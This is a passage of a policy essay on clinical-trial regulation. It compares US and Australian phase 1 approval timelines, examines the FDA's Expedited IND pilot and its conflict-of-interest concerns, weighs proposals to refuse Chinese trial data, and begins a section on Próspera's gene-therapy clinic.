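Australia also asks the company for animal data on safety and on where the drug goes in the body. American companies usually add evidence that the drug has a useful effect in animals because they believe the FDA expects it, although the agency doesn't technically require it.

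Once the data are complete, writing the IND takes a few weeks and the FDA's review takes 30 days. IFP estimates that the ethics review and the hospital contract then add roughly six months in the United States, while HHS gives a figure of up to 13 months. In Australia, companies can submit parts of the file to the ethics committee as they finish them, and all hospitals use a common contract. HHS reports that Australian trials can begin within 70 days of the final protocol.

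| Step | United States | Australia |
|---|---|---|
| Making the drug and testing its quality | Often close to commercial standards | 6 to 9 months shorter |
| Animal studies | Safety, and usually evidence of an effect | Safety and distribution in the body |
| Writing the file | A few weeks, once all the data are ready | Shorter file, sent in parts |
| National regulator | 30-day review | Notice only |
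| Ethics review and hospital contract | About 6 months, mostly after the FDA's review | Science and ethics reviewed together; common contract |
| Total | About 26.5 months | About 19 months |

The FDA's review makes up less than 4% of the American total.

The other numbers are less consistent. Saving six to nine months on manufacturing and several more after the review should produce a gap of more than 7.5 months. The gap may be smaller because the steps overlap, so finishing one early doesn't help a company still waiting for another. But IFP also gives 18 to 24 months for the American process in its text, which is less than in its chart, and puts Australia's lead at six to 12 months, depending on the type of drug.

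These estimates rest largely on IFP's interviews with executives and investors who had worked in both systems, because there is little public information about what the FDA asks for in practice. The interviewees know the subject well, but those who took a trial to Australia are likely to be the ones it suited, and many would gain from lighter rules at home. IFP also used the health department's announcements as a source, so the agreement between IFP and the department is weaker confirmation than it looks.

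The one HHS figure that doesn't depend on anyone's memory is the average time between a company's request for a preliminary meeting with the FDA and its IND submission, which is 380 days, with a range of almost 700 days. But companies spend much of that time on experiments, some of which any country would require. The evidence is good enough to show that Australia is faster, probably by six months to a year, but not to show how much of the American time is wasted.

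### What the time costs a company

IFP puts the cost of a phase 1 trial at $1.2 million to $2.5 million in Australia and $1.4 million to $6.6 million in the United States, with Australian costs about 28% lower before tax incentives. A company without revenue can then get back up to $870,000 on a $2 million trial through Australia's 43.5% tax rebate. Work that costs a dollar in the United States would therefore cost about 72 cents in Australia, or about 41 cents after the rebate if all the spending qualifies. IFP's summary gives a more cautious estimate of roughly half the American cost.

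The time is worth more than either saving. IFP's typical small biotechnology company spends about $2 million a month, so 7.5 months cost it $15 million, more than twice the price of the most expensive American trial in IFP's range. This overstates the loss, because some of that money pays for useful work the company would do anyway. But it explains why a founder might run a trial in Australia even without a rebate.

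The rebate itself is not evidence of wasteful rules. Australian taxpayers pay for it, and Congress could offer American companies the same deal without changing any safety requirements.

### Which steps protect someone

The case for reform is strongest for hospital contracts. Much of the negotiation is about whether the hospital or the sponsor pays if a participant is harmed. The participant needs to know that someone will pay, and a standard contract can settle that as well as a negotiated one.

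Ethics review is almost as easy. A board that starts before the FDA has finished can read the same protocol and ask the same questions as one that waits. It can't take account of the FDA's findings and must look again if the agency demands changes, but most trials get through the FDA without a hold. HHS also complains that when a trial runs at dozens of hospitals, each may review an identical document, and the FDA is considering a rule that would require a single board. That would mostly speed up later trials, because first-in-human studies seldom need many hospitals.

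Slow review sometimes works against the participants. Suppose a protocol calls for three patients at each dose, and the first two show that the dose is too low to do anything. The doctors can give a third patient a dose they know to be useless, or they can ask to change the protocol. IFP cites a Tufts University finding that a change takes 260 days on average, from when someone sees the need for it to the last approval. In Australia, the sponsor sends the change only to the ethics committee.

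Manufacturing data are harder to judge because only some of them are unnecessary. The FDA recommends stability data that cover the length of the trial, yet some companies submit more than six months' worth, which does nothing to protect a volunteer who takes the drug for two weeks. But the same part of the file contains evidence on impurities and on whether batches are consistent, which does protect people. The National Center for Health Research's *Expedited Investigational New Drug (IND) Pilot Program* (2026), a comment to the FDA from a non-profit group that studies the safety of medical products, points out that most clinical holds in an FDA study of 2013 applications involved manufacturing deficiencies. Companies may be preparing data nobody needs without preparing enough of the data that protect volunteers.

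So it matters whether a reform clarifies what companies can leave out under the existing standard or removes that standard. Australia formally exempts phase 1 trials from good manufacturing practice, the rules on factories, equipment, staff training and records. American law applies those rules to every drug. The FDA has relaxed its own regulations for phase 1, but IFP thinks the statute still makes companies and reviewers overcautious. IFP wants Congress to exempt early trials and have the FDA write a separate standard for them, but whether that would be safe depends on what the new standard requires.

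The demand for evidence that a drug works in animals may also be less pointless than IFP suggests. IFP is right that animals can be poor models for cell and gene therapies. But giving anyone an untested drug is justified partly by having some reason to expect it to work, especially when the patient could have joined a different trial. An ethics committee should ask for that reason even if no rule requires it to come from animal experiments.

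Reformers also disagree about who causes the excess. HHS mostly describes companies that misunderstand the requirements, though it admits the FDA has not explained them clearly. IFP adds that FDA review teams often enforce customary practices as if they were requirements. If companies have misread the rules, clearer guidance should solve the problem. If reviewers ask for more than the guidance does, a company that follows the guidance risks a clinical hold, and at $2 million a month it may sensibly prefer to collect the extra data. The FDA would then have to change how its reviewers behave.

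### What delay costs patients

Reformers also object to delay on moral grounds, because people die before a treatment that would have saved them reaches its first trial. Injured volunteers are known and their families can complain, but nobody can identify the patients who would have lived if a drug had arrived sooner. A regulator that looks only at the injuries will therefore be too cautious.

Delaying a drug that works can cost many lives. If a drug would save 1,000 lives a year, and its first trial and every later step happen 7.5 months late, 625 people die who would otherwise have lived. Nobody knows at the start which drugs will work, however, and IFP notes that about 90% of new medicines fail between the laboratory and the market. At that rate, the expected loss is about 60 lives for each such candidate. That is still large compared with the risk to the few dozen people in a typical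 first-in-human trial.

The example favors the reformers' case, though, because few new drugs save 1,000 people a year whom existing treatments would not. An early delay may also not push back the later steps by the same amount. The National Center for Health Research cites a median of about 8.3 years of clinical development for innovative drugs between 2010 and 2020, and a drug that starts early may reach the market no sooner if it later spends a year looking for participants.

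American companies can also avoid much of the delay already by running trials abroad. IFP reports that North American biotechnology companies sponsor 42% of Australia's phase 1 cancer trials. When a company runs its trial abroad, slow procedures in the United States do little harm to future patients. They still harm American patients who wanted to join the trial, and researchers who lack the money or contacts to run one in another country.

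The harm from delay also depends on who takes part. A healthy volunteer loses nothing medically if a trial starts six months late, but could be badly hurt if the company skipped a useful check. A patient who is dying of cancer and has run out of treatments may have only six months to live, though the chance that an early trial would have helped is usually small.

The moral argument is strongest for treatments made for a single patient, because the patient who would bear the risk of a faster process is the same one who may die waiting. IFP's example is the gene-editing therapy that scientists designed for an infant known as baby KJ, who had an otherwise fatal disease. Those scientists warn that they can't easily repeat the work for many other children because of manufacturing requirements designed for commercial products. A company can spread the cost of meeting those requirements over thousands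 of customers, which isn't possible when the treatment is made for one child.

Even when a drug fails, finding out early leaves the company money to test another that may help patients. But if lighter requirements let weaker candidates into human trials, more volunteers will take drugs that help no one. Reformers need to show that they can reduce delay without weakening the screening that keeps those drugs out of trials.

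This arithmetic is necessary only for checks that occasionally catch something, not for a delay that protects nobody, such as a month spent arguing over standard contract terms. To judge those checks, we would need to know how often each one prevents an injury and how many months it takes. IFP and HHS estimate only the months. On injuries, IFP relies on the lack of evidence that Australian volunteers fare worse.

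### Operation TrialBlazer and the Expedited IND pilot

Much of Operation TrialBlazer, which HHS launched in June 2026, consists of telling companies what they don't have to do. The FDA has rewritten its web page on manufacturing data for phase 1, opened a telephone line for questions about early trials, and drafted guidance that would reduce animal testing for some antibodies and cancer drugs. The FDA estimates that companies can save six to 12 months by preparing only the data that phase 1 requires. If that is right, clear guidance alone could close most or all of the gap with Australia.

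The more ambitious Expedited IND pilot brings in outside experts, called qualified research institutions, to help companies prepare their applications. The FDA's *Expedited Investigational New Drug Pilot Program* (2026), the notice proposing the scheme, says these could be university hospitals, healthcare networks, contract research organisations or regulatory consultants. An institution would need expertise in toxicology, clinical medicine and manufacturing, a record of successful applications, and access to an ethics board and a trial site, either its own or a partner's.

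The institution gives the sponsor written recommendations on each part of the IND. Each finished part goes to the FDA through an online platform along with those recommendations, and the agency comments on it without waiting for the rest. The 30-day clock starts when the last part arrives. Because the FDA will have seen everything else by then, it may clear the trial before the 30 days are over. Meanwhile, the institution helps the ethics board and the hospital prepare.

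The FDA keeps all its powers. It alone decides whether a trial may begin, and it can still impose a clinical hold, inspect a trial, disqualify a doctor or restrict an ethics board. The institution's advice is not binding, and companies can still apply in the ordinary way. In its June notice, the FDA said it expected sponsors to pay the institutions directly after the pilot, and that it would neither set nor collect the fees.

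The proposal drew more than 200 comments, as Eglovitch reported in *Pharmaceutical groups raise questions about FDA’s expedited IND pilot* (2026). On 15 September the FDA (2026) announced the final design and invited applications until 30 October. In November the acting commissioner, Kyle Diamantas, spoke of significant public interest, according to RAPS's *Acting FDA commissioner touts strong interest in early-stage trial pilot*. In late November, the agency's page on the programme did not give the number of applications or name any participants. BioCentury's *FDA moving fast on expedited IND pilot* (2026) reported in August that the FDA planned to select the outside reviewers by the end of the year and companies would start submitting INDs in 2027, so it is not yet known whether the pilot saves any time.

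### Is the FDA the cause of the delay?

The National Center for Health Research opposes the pilot as proposed, partly because the FDA has not shown that its 30-day review is a major obstacle. The group wants the agency to publish current data on whether delays come from the FDA or from companies' own unfinished work. It would prefer the FDA to start with better guidance, clearer templates and more consultation before companies apply.

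This objection does little to weaken IFP's argument, since IFP itself says that blaming the FDA's review for most of the delay is a common misunderstanding. The objection is stronger against the pilot, which partly aims to shorten the review and reduce the number of holds. Neither change would save much time if the review takes a month and few trials fail it.

Reformers can reply that the pilot's main benefit comes earlier. A company now gets one advisory meeting before it submits an IND, and HHS says the wait for it is often up to 60 days. In FDA's *America Must Address Early Clinical Development* (2026), Karim Mikhail, head of the agency's centre for biological products, argues that a single meeting can't settle every question about animal studies, manufacturing and trial design, so companies collect extra data for fear of a hold. With rolling review, a company could find out that a six-month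 study is unnecessary before paying for it.

This is a good reply, but even on this account the FDA causes delay by leaving companies uncertain before they apply. The reply also doesn't settle whether companies need an outside institution to resolve that uncertainty. The FDA could answer more questions itself, and PhRMA, the drug industry's lobby group, told the agency that an outside review may add little where the FDA has already given enough feedback.

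### Advisers whom the sponsor pays

The National Center for Health Research also objects to the conflict of interest. A single institution might take a sponsor's money for advice, run the trial, house the ethics board that reviews it and profit from the resulting patents. Even an institution that only gives advice would want the sponsor to come back with its next drug. The group fears that such advisers will play down warning signs from animal studies, accept risky doses or weaken the consent process.

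A column in the trade publication Clinical Leader (2026) calls the fee arrangement a governance gap. The FDA asked commenters how to prevent conflicts of interest in the institutions but declined any role in how sponsors pay them.

Reformers can answer that sponsors already pay for this kind of help. HHS says that companies without their own regulatory staff may spend millions on outside advisers, whose recommendations the FDA normally never sees but would see in the pilot. The FDA also depends partly on fees from the companies it regulates, and few people think it should stop reviewing drugs for that reason.

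However, a company that dislikes the FDA's answer has no other U.S. drug regulator to pay, while one that dislikes an institution's answer can take its next project to a more agreeable institution. This gives institutions a reason to be lenient even if every adviser is honest. Assigning institutions to sponsors would weaken that incentive, but FDA Law Blog's *FDA’s Expedited IND Pilot Comes Into Focus* reported that the agency intended to have sponsors and institutions apply in pairs.

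Supporters and opponents of the pilot largely agree on the safeguards. The MRCT Center (2026), a research centre on clinical trials at Harvard and Brigham and Women's Hospital, thinks the idea is worth testing. The Center would separate the staff who help a sponsor from those who assess the sponsor's application, and ban any payment that depends on approval or on how soon the trial starts. It also wants disagreements between the sponsor, the institution and the FDA to stay visible in the record. The National Center for Health Research asks for much the same separation, and wants the FDA to receive the institution's assessment unedited. The final programme includes conflict-of-interest requirements.

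The conflict of interest is a fairly weak objection to the pilot. As long as the FDA's own reviewers read the whole file, a biased recommendation is more likely to waste their time than to endanger a volunteer. The objection is much stronger against what IFP wants to follow the pilot. IFP regards the pilot as a step towards the Australian system, and wants Congress to let the FDA rely on an institution's judgement about whether a trial may proceed. An adviser chosen and paid by the sponsor could then be the last person to check the toxicology before someone takes the drug.

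The pilot may not save much time unless the FDA relies on the institutions. The Biotechnology Innovation Organization, a trade group, warned that the pilot could add another layer of review if the agency has to examine both the institution's advice and the data behind it. IFP and the MRCT Center share this worry. The pilot would be safest if the FDA repeated all the work, but that might also be the slowest way to run it.

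ACRO (2026), the trade association for contract research organisations, supports the FDA's effort, but its members could profit from selling the advice. The companies that would buy it are more doubtful. The Alliance for Regenerative Medicine, which represents developers of cell and gene therapies, fears that the pilot will favour large sponsors that can afford the fees and already know the right institutions. Small companies have the most to gain from a faster start, so the MRCT Center suggests subsidies or vouchers for them.

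### Who will do the reading

Thomas Bollyky, a global health specialist at the Council on Foreign Relations, has drawn attention to the FDA's staffing. In March 2025 the health department announced that it would cut about 3,500 jobs at the agency, though it said that drug reviewers would keep theirs. In its notice about the pilot, the FDA mentions "longstanding resource constraints facing FDA reviewers". Under rolling review, these reviewers must read applications in pieces, comment on each piece quickly and look again when the company changes something. An agency that is short of reviewers will struggle to do this for more than a few companies, even if its rules allow more.

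Reformers reply that the institutions will catch mistakes before the FDA sees them, so its reviewers can spend less time on holds and requests for missing information and more on the difficult questions. That is plausible, but the pilot is meant to test it. The MRCT Center therefore wants the FDA to measure the whole period from a sponsor's first contact with an institution to the first dose. If the agency counted only the time after the institution had finished, a company could spend an extra four months with its advisers, get through the FDA in two weeks instead of four, and count as a success. The National Center for Health Research also wants the FDA to publish the serious injuries in these trials and the major problems that the institutions missed.

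## The case for refusing foreign data that cannot be checked

The FDA can insist on reports of serious injuries from an American trial because it can stop the trial. It has no such power over a trial that a hospital in Shanghai runs without an American IND, and it may not hear of the trial until long after the last dose. But it can still refuse the trial's data, and this matters to most companies because they hope to sell in the United States eventually, which they can't do unless the FDA accepts their evidence. Those who distrust foreign data want the FDA to refuse it more often, above all when it comes from China. China's share of the world's new trials rose from 1% in 2009 to about 30% in 2024, according to Bollyky's testimony to a House subcommittee, *Maintaining America's Leadership in Biomedical Innovation* (2026).

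### What the FDA already requires

Until 2008, a foreign trial run outside the IND system could support an American application only if it followed the 1989 Declaration of Helsinki or local law, whichever protected participants better. FDA's *Human Subject Protection* (2008) replaced this test with a requirement to follow good clinical practice. The FDA explained that the Declaration gives no guidance on how to run a trial properly, and that the World Medical Association can rewrite it without the agency's agreement. The US government also disagreed with parts of the 2000 version, including its position on placebos. The change gave the FDA a firmer basis for judging data quality. It also dropped the promise of the best proven treatment for every control group, which had been the issue in the AZT dispute.

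The rule, 21 CFR 312.120, sets two main conditions. The trial must follow good clinical practice, which includes getting an independent ethics committee's approval before the trial starts and, except in some emergencies, participants' free consent. The FDA must also be able to validate the data by inspecting the site if it considers this necessary. *Foreign clinical studies not conducted under an IND*, the FDA regulation's full text, also requires the sponsor to describe the doctors' qualifications, how they obtained consent, what incentives they offered participants and how the sponsor monitored the work. The FDA can waive any of these requirements in the interest of public health.

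The FDA doesn't have to inspect a trial before accepting its results. If a trial doesn't meet the conditions for acceptance, the FDA won't count the data in the drug's favour but will still examine them, because they may reveal a danger. One of the recent proposals doesn't distinguish between relying on data and examining them.

FDA's *Foreign data* (21 CFR 314.106) sets further conditions for a company that wants approval on foreign data alone. The data must apply to American patients and medical practice, and the investigators must be of recognised competence. The FDA must be able to validate the data, by inspection or otherwise, if it sees a need.

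The best-known application to fail was for sintilimab, a lung cancer immunotherapy from the Chinese company Innovent and its American partner Lilly. They had tested it only in China, in a trial designed to win approval there. In February 2022 the FDA's cancer advisers voted 14 to 1 that the companies should run another trial, and the agency rejected the drug the following month. According to BioPharm International's *FDA Nixes Approvals Based Only on Foreign Data*, the agency objected that the trial did not reflect the racial diversity of the US population. The control group had also received chemotherapy alone, although American patients could already get an immunotherapy with it. At least 25 other applications based mainly on Chinese data were then in preparation or under review. Applied Clinical Trials' *FDA Nixes Approvals Based Only on Foreign Data* reported that Richard Pazdur, who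 led the FDA's cancer centre, had warned that they might meet similar objections.

The FDA therefore rejected sintilimab because the trial data were not relevant enough. It did not need proof that a Chinese doctor had falsified anything, and it could have raised the same objections to a flawless trial run only in Norway. The agency has been more willing to accept foreign data on novel drugs for patients with few alternatives. In October 2023 it approved toripalimab, another Chinese immunotherapy, for a rare cancer of the upper throat, based largely on trials in Asia.

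More recently, in November 2026, the FDA rejected ivonescimab, a drug developed by the Chinese company Akeso (Yicai Global, *China's Akeso Sinks After US FDA Rejects License Application*, 2026). Akeso's American partner, Summit, had applied to use it with chemotherapy in lung cancer patients who had already taken a targeted drug (The Cancer Letter, *FDA rejects ivonescimab regimen for patients with NSCLC*, 2026). *Summit shares fall as FDA rejects closely watched PD-1/VEGF drug* (Gardner, 2026) attributes the rejection to the drug's initial failure to extend survival. That would have been a problem wherever the trial took place, so the decision is easy to misread as a refusal of foreign data.

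### How often inspectors go to China

The power to inspect does little good if the FDA rarely uses it. Bollyky cites a study in which Courtney McGuire and colleagues examined 2,732 FDA inspections of clinical trials between January 2016 and July 2023. Of these, 2,541 took place in the United States and only 20 in China, fewer than in Japan or Europe.

There are two other counts. Huiyao Huang and colleagues found 45 inspections of trials in China between January 2009 and July 2023. The Government Accountability Office, which audits federal agencies for Congress, counted 46 inspections of Chinese trial sites from fiscal year 2012 to 1 March 2023. The figure of 20 is lower mainly because it covers about half as many years as the 45 and includes only inspections connected with applications to sell a drug. Huang's team and the Office probably differed in what they counted as an inspection, since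 the Office found more in a shorter period that lies entirely within the longer one. The disagreement matters little, because all three counts work out at roughly three or four inspections a year.

It is harder to say how many inspections there should have been, because we would need to know how many Chinese sites contributed to American applications. China's share of the world's trials is no substitute, since most Chinese trials never come before the FDA. An older figure gives some idea of the gap for foreign trials as a whole. In 2010 the US health department reported that more than half of all trial sites were abroad, according to *HHS and Congress Push to Streamline and Onshore Clinical Trials*, a briefing by the law firm Cooley. In McGuire's later period, only 7% of inspections were abroad.

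The count also leaves out much of what worries people about China. Inspections for marketing applications usually cover the large, late trials meant to prove a drug works. A first-in-human trial run under Chinese rules reaches the FDA only if the sponsor later cites it in an IND. Bollyky also finds it unclear whether the agency has inspected any foreign ethics committees or contract research organisations.

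The House Select Committee on the Chinese Communist Party alleges that an investigator at a military hospital in Beijing obstructed the FDA in 2021 and again in 2024 by requiring its inspectors to recognise China's claims over Taiwan. IANS's *US House panel seeks curbs on Chinese drug-trial data* (2026) points out that this is the committee's account, and that it doesn't show that trials at the hospital produced unreliable results. But the FDA can refuse data under existing law without showing that they are unreliable. Under the 2008 rule, if the FDA considers an inspection necessary and can't carry one out, the data can't support an application unless the agency grants a waiver.

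### China's own campaign against bad data

In July 2015 China's drug regulator ordered the sponsors of 1,622 pending applications to check their own trial data, and threatened penalties for any false data its inspectors later found. Sponsors withdrew most of the applications over the following months. A withdrawal shows only that a company preferred not to face an inspection. Some companies had probably invented data, while others had incomplete records or a copycat drug that wasn't worth defending. The widely repeated claim that 80% of Chinese trial data were fraudulent comes from a misreading of these withdrawals. Even on the most charitable reading, though, many sponsors did not trust their own records.

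The reforms that followed made Chinese trials more credible and more attractive. According to Bollyky, China let foreign companies include Chinese sites in multi-country trials in 2015 and joined the International Council for Harmonisation in 2017. From 2018 it cut its review of new trials from years to months and then to weeks. Bollyky thinks China cracked down on falsified data to win this business. If that is right, competition for trials raised standards, because a sponsor won't pay for data that foreign regulators reject. China also had domestic reasons to crack down, since its own patients were taking the drugs in those applications.

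The campaign dealt with applications to the drug regulator. It did much less for investigator-initiated trials, which bypass that regulator. A blanket judgement on "Chinese data" therefore treats a system that China has spent a decade repairing the same as one that outsiders can hardly examine.

### Protection and rivalry

People who want to refuse Chinese data give two reasons, often in the same sentence. One is that participants in China may suffer harm that nobody reports, and American patients may then take drugs based on false results. The other is that China is a strategic rival, and the United States should not depend on it for medicines.

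The second argument concerns supply and skills. Bollyky reports that 92% of the key ingredients for America's amoxicillin, its most prescribed antibiotic, now come from China, which has already restricted exports of other goods to pressure foreign governments. *China could 'corner' biopharma sector with new plan, US panel warns* (Gardner, 2026) reports that a US commission warned in November 2026 that dependence could leave American patients exposed to "supply chain weaponization". Bollyky also fears losing skills. The United States developed Covid-19 vaccines within months partly because it had networks of hospitals ready to run trials, and a country that sends its early trials abroad may not have them in the next emergency.

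These are serious concerns, but refusing trial data is a clumsy way to address them. China's leverage over amoxicillin comes from its factories, and refusing every Chinese trial would not reopen an American factory. Beijing could do little to cut off the supply of a cancer drug that doctors first tested in Shanghai but an American company now makes in Indiana. The argument about skills supports refusal better, since refusing the data would bring some trials back to the United States.

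We can tell the two motives apart by asking which countries a restriction covers and when it would end. A rule meant to protect people would apply to any country where the FDA can't check a trial, and would stop applying once inspectors had checked it. If a rule names particular countries and stays in force no matter how good the trial records are, its purpose is mainly strategic.

The most clearly strategic proposal came from the House Appropriations Committee in late April 2026. In a report accompanying the FDA's annual funding bill, the committee sought to stop the agency from "accepting, reviewing, or considering" the clinical data in an IND if they came from a trial in China, Russia, Iran or North Korea. Hogan Lovells' *House committee report signals limits on foreign clinical data* gives the committee's reasons, which include unverifiable safety standards and the risk of passing scientific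 know-how to an adversary. But the ban would apply even if a sponsor opened its records to inspectors.

Its scope also makes little sense as protection, because the report language doesn't cover applications to sell a drug, where false data could harm the most patients. Existing rules require an IND to summarise earlier human experience with the drug, including foreign experience that bears on safety. If a volunteer in Shanghai had died of liver failure, the FDA would want to know before an American took the same drug, but a ban on "considering" Chinese data might force it to disregard that death.

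In August 2026 John Moolenaar, who chairs the Select Committee, and Representative Ben Cline wrote to the FDA after reports of three deaths in Chinese gene-editing trials. They asked it to refuse Chinese data, in both INDs and marketing applications, unless it had inspected the trial site in person within the previous 12 months. This proposal is much closer to a protective rule, because a sponsor can satisfy it. But it applies only to China, and if the FDA kept doing three or four inspections a year, it would exclude nearly all Chinese data. The FDA would also have to inspect the site before the application, but it now usually learns that a first-in-human trial took place when it receives the application.

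The committee's own report followed on 23 November. *Select Committee Releases Prescription America* (Select Committee on the CCP, 2026) lists 12 recommendations, including restrictions on Chinese trial data and an outright ban on data from military hospitals and from Xinjiang. The ban has both a protective and a strategic reason. The committee says Chinese officials impeded inspections at both, and BioCentury's *House Select Committee wants FDA to bar applications* (2024) reported that the committee opposed trials at military hospitals because it believed they strengthened China's armed forces. The committee also recommends pressing the International Council for Harmonisation to suspend China's membership. This is hard to defend as protection for anyone, because it would weaken China's tie to the body that writes the standard for honest trial data.

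Public pressure has already had some effect. AbbVie, Bristol Myers Squibb, Lilly, Merck and Pfizer have told the Select Committee on the CCP that they won't start new trials at Chinese military hospitals, IANS reports. The headline of the committee's *Select Committee Investigation* (2026) extends this to Xinjiang. None of the companies has promised to leave China altogether.

In a draft bill released in May, Representative Jake Auchincloss, a Democrat, proposes requiring companies to collect clinical data in the United States by default. The health secretary could allow exceptions after checking that a foreign trial followed good clinical practice and that its results apply to American healthcare. Auchincloss opposes the House ban on Chinese data and prefers surprise inspections, according to BioCentury's *Auchincloss bill would embed trials in routine care, speed FIH starts* (2026). He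 would address the rivalry with China separately, by letting Chinese companies sell drugs in the United States only through joint ventures with American owners. This keeps the two motives apart better than the other proposals do. However, a default against foreign data would also burden well-run trials in countries such as Australia and Germany.

| Proposal | Data it would restrict | Way to satisfy it | Main purpose | Status |
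|---|---|---|---|---|
| House Appropriations report, April 2026 | INDs using data from China, Russia, Iran or North Korea | None | Strategic | Not binding, even if the bill passes |
| Moolenaar and Cline letter, August 2026 | All applications using Chinese data | Site inspection within the previous 12 months | Protective, but close to a ban in practice | A request to the FDA, which has made no such rule |
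| Select Committee report, November 2026 | Chinese data, with a full ban for military hospitals and Xinjiang | None for the banned sites | Both | Recommendations only |
| Auchincloss draft, May 2026 | Applications without American data | Exception from the health secretary | Relevance to US patients, and more trials at home | Discussion draft; introduction planned for autumn 2026 and again in early 2027 |

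BioCentury's *Proposed ban on China clinical trial data reflects deep concerns in Washington* (2026) judged the House language unlikely to survive. Auchincloss's approach is more promising because he hopes to attach his bill to the law that renews the FDA's user fees, which Congress must pass or extend by 1 October 2027. Bills that haven't passed when the present Congress ends in January must start again, but Bilodeau (2026), in *5 pharma policy fights to watch in the next Congress*, expects that scrutiny of China could tighten under the new majority.

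### Objections to refusal

The evidence that Chinese participants don't give proper consent is weaker than the politicians suggest. BioCentury's *Thin evidence underpins Congress' probe of China trial consent* (2026) found that the Select Committee's letters to drug companies echoed a memo circulating on Capitol Hill and raised ethical concerns that are not unique to China. The Trovan trial and Kingori's "empty choice", for example, both come from Africa. If poor consent justifies refusing data, the FDA should refuse data from any country where it finds poor consent.

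This objection refutes the case for a rule that singles out China for its ethics, but it doesn't answer the argument about checking. A Chinese family or doctor who wants to report a death faces censorship that most other host countries don't have, and the alleged obstruction of inspectors would, if true, directly undermine the condition in the 2008 rule. Those are reasons to demand more proof from some Chinese sites, however good their consent forms are.

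Refusal could also deprive patients of useful drugs. Some Americans already travel to China for cancer treatment. Allen (2026) reports in *As Politicians Argue About China, US Patients Find Cutting-Edge Treatment There* that investors and patients think a clampdown on collaboration could hurt everyone. Chinese companies had almost 4,400 novel drugs in development by 2024. Even Bollyky, who wants the United States to depend less on China, accepts that some of these drugs may bring significant benefits.

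A ban at the IND stage would make sponsors repeat work, though it wouldn't forbid the drugs. Suppose a trial in Guangzhou has found that a cancer drug does nothing at the three lowest doses and damages the heart at the highest. If an American trial can't use that evidence, it has to start again at the lowest dose, and some dying patients will take doses that the sponsor already knows are useless. But if the Chinese results are false, those patients need the protection of a repeat trial. Three or four inspections a year are too few to show how often Chinese data are wrong, so we don't know which case is more common.

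The repeated trials might not take place in the United States. Hogan Lovells suggests that companies consider the European Union or Australia for their early studies, or bring their Chinese drugs to the IND stage before a ban takes effect. A sponsor that moved from China's IND route to Australia's notification route would face less review by a regulator.

Refusal also comes too late to protect the participants, as does the European Union's rule on foreign trials. Any harm is irreversible by then, as Bollyky says. If a badly run trial produced honest data, refusing the data adds a loss, because the participants then took the risk for nothing.

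Defenders can reply that a known rule changes behaviour before the trial begins. This is plausible for a large company planning to sell in the United States. A small Chinese company may have no such plan and may just hope that someone will buy its drug if it works. The rule can still affect that company through the price buyers offer. Hogan Lovells advises buyers to consider possible data restrictions when they value a Chinese drug, so a seller whose records would fail an inspection should expect a lower offer, but only if buyers check carefully.

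### Paying for inspections and knowing about trials earlier

Bollyky proposes that companies pay a fee when they use foreign clinical data in an IND, and that the FDA spend the money on more and better inspections of research sites. A similar fee for foreign drug factories helped the agency find breaches of manufacturing standards. The FDA needs the staff, as its two main centres for reviewing drugs and biological products are still 18% and 16% smaller than at the start of fiscal year 2025. The fee would also avoid the conflict of interest in the Expedited IND pilot, because a sponsor couldn't choose a more agreeable inspector next time.

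A trial is harder to inspect than a factory, though, because a phase 1 trial may have ended before the FDA knew it existed. Comparing the submitted results with hospital charts and looking for missing consent forms is still a good way to catch invented data, but inspectors can't go back and watch doctors explain the risks to patients. And a fee won't get inspectors into a hospital that refuses to admit them, so the FDA would still have to be ready to reject the data.

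Registration in advance would let the FDA inspect a foreign trial while it was running and notice if the sponsor stopped reporting. A sponsor that might later want to use the trial in the United States would have to notify the FDA before the first dose, name the sites, send the protocol, and then report deaths as they happened. Leading medical journals have applied a simple version of this rule since 2005, refusing to publish trials that researchers did not register before enrolling patients.

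Registration would cost sponsors far less than a full IND, which they can already file for a foreign trial if they want the FDA's review from the start. It would also protect participants less, because the agency would receive the protocol without having to approve it. Some small companies would fail to register because they had not yet considered the American market, so the FDA would need to grant waivers, and every waiver would weaken the rule. But registration would make the inspection fee much more useful, because inspectors would know where to go while they could still prevent problems. A sponsor that hid a death would also be breaking a condition it had accepted in advance.

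Bollyky doubts that better inspection can close the gap, and concludes that the best hope for oversight is more first-in-human trials in the United States. He would attract them with a narrow notification route for lower-risk studies, modelled on Australia's. Cooley notes that the House Appropriations Committee, in the same report that would bar Chinese data, encourages the FDA to test an Australian-style scheme. The committee would thus reject Chinese trials even when China's regulator had reviewed the file, while allowing American trials that no regulator had reviewed. That is defensible only if the FDA inspects the American trials, and Bollyky reports that it now carries out fewer trial inspections than in 2017.

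## The case for letting people choose the rules they accept

Advocates of individual choice argue that competent adults have a right to take risks with their own bodies, that no regulator is entitled to be the sole judge of which risks are worth taking, and that places that try lighter rules produce knowledge everyone can use. If all three premises are true, governments should let adults accept a treatment under lighter rules than their own country's.

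The first and most familiar premise is self-ownership, the view that people have final authority over their own bodies. An adult may climb Everest, give a kidney to a stranger or refuse a blood transfusion that would save their life. Believers in self-ownership ask why the same adult needs a government's permission to accept an injection. The usual answer is that buying a treatment also involves a seller, and governments regulate sellers in most trades. American law gives the premise little support. In 2007 a federal appeals court held that terminally ill patients have no constitutional right to drugs that have passed only phase 1 trials.

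The second premise is that regulators make mistakes. An agency that delays a good drug harms patients who never agreed to wait and can't turn to another agency without leaving the country. The third is that a place with lighter rules can test which rules are needed. If people there do well, other countries can drop the checks that proved useless, and only volunteers are harmed if the results are bad.

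### Gene therapy in Próspera

Próspera is a privately run city on the Honduran island of Roatán. It is one of the country's special zones, called ZEDEs after their Spanish initials. Tercera Información's *Honduras* (2026) describes these as territory that foreign companies can run with their own rules, courts and taxes. A medical company in Próspera can follow established best practice, propose its own rules, or adopt those of a country in the OECD, a group of mostly rich nations. An insurance policy replaces an agency's approval. Próspera advertises that this cuts regulatory costs from about $300 million to about $300,000. The comparison is misleading if the larger figure includes trials of whether a product works, since insurance doesn't test that.

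The best-known company there is Minicircle, from Austin, Texas, which set up a clinical site in 2021, according to the trade publication Pharmaceutical Technology. Minicircle injects a plasmid, a small ring of DNA that makes the body produce more of a chosen protein without changing the person's genome. Its first product raises levels of follistatin, a protein that promotes muscle growth. Syfrah, a website that reproduces trial registrations, lists a study with a target of 43 participants. Staff watch them briefly at the clinic and take blood before the injection and three months later. Participants can report side effects through an online form.

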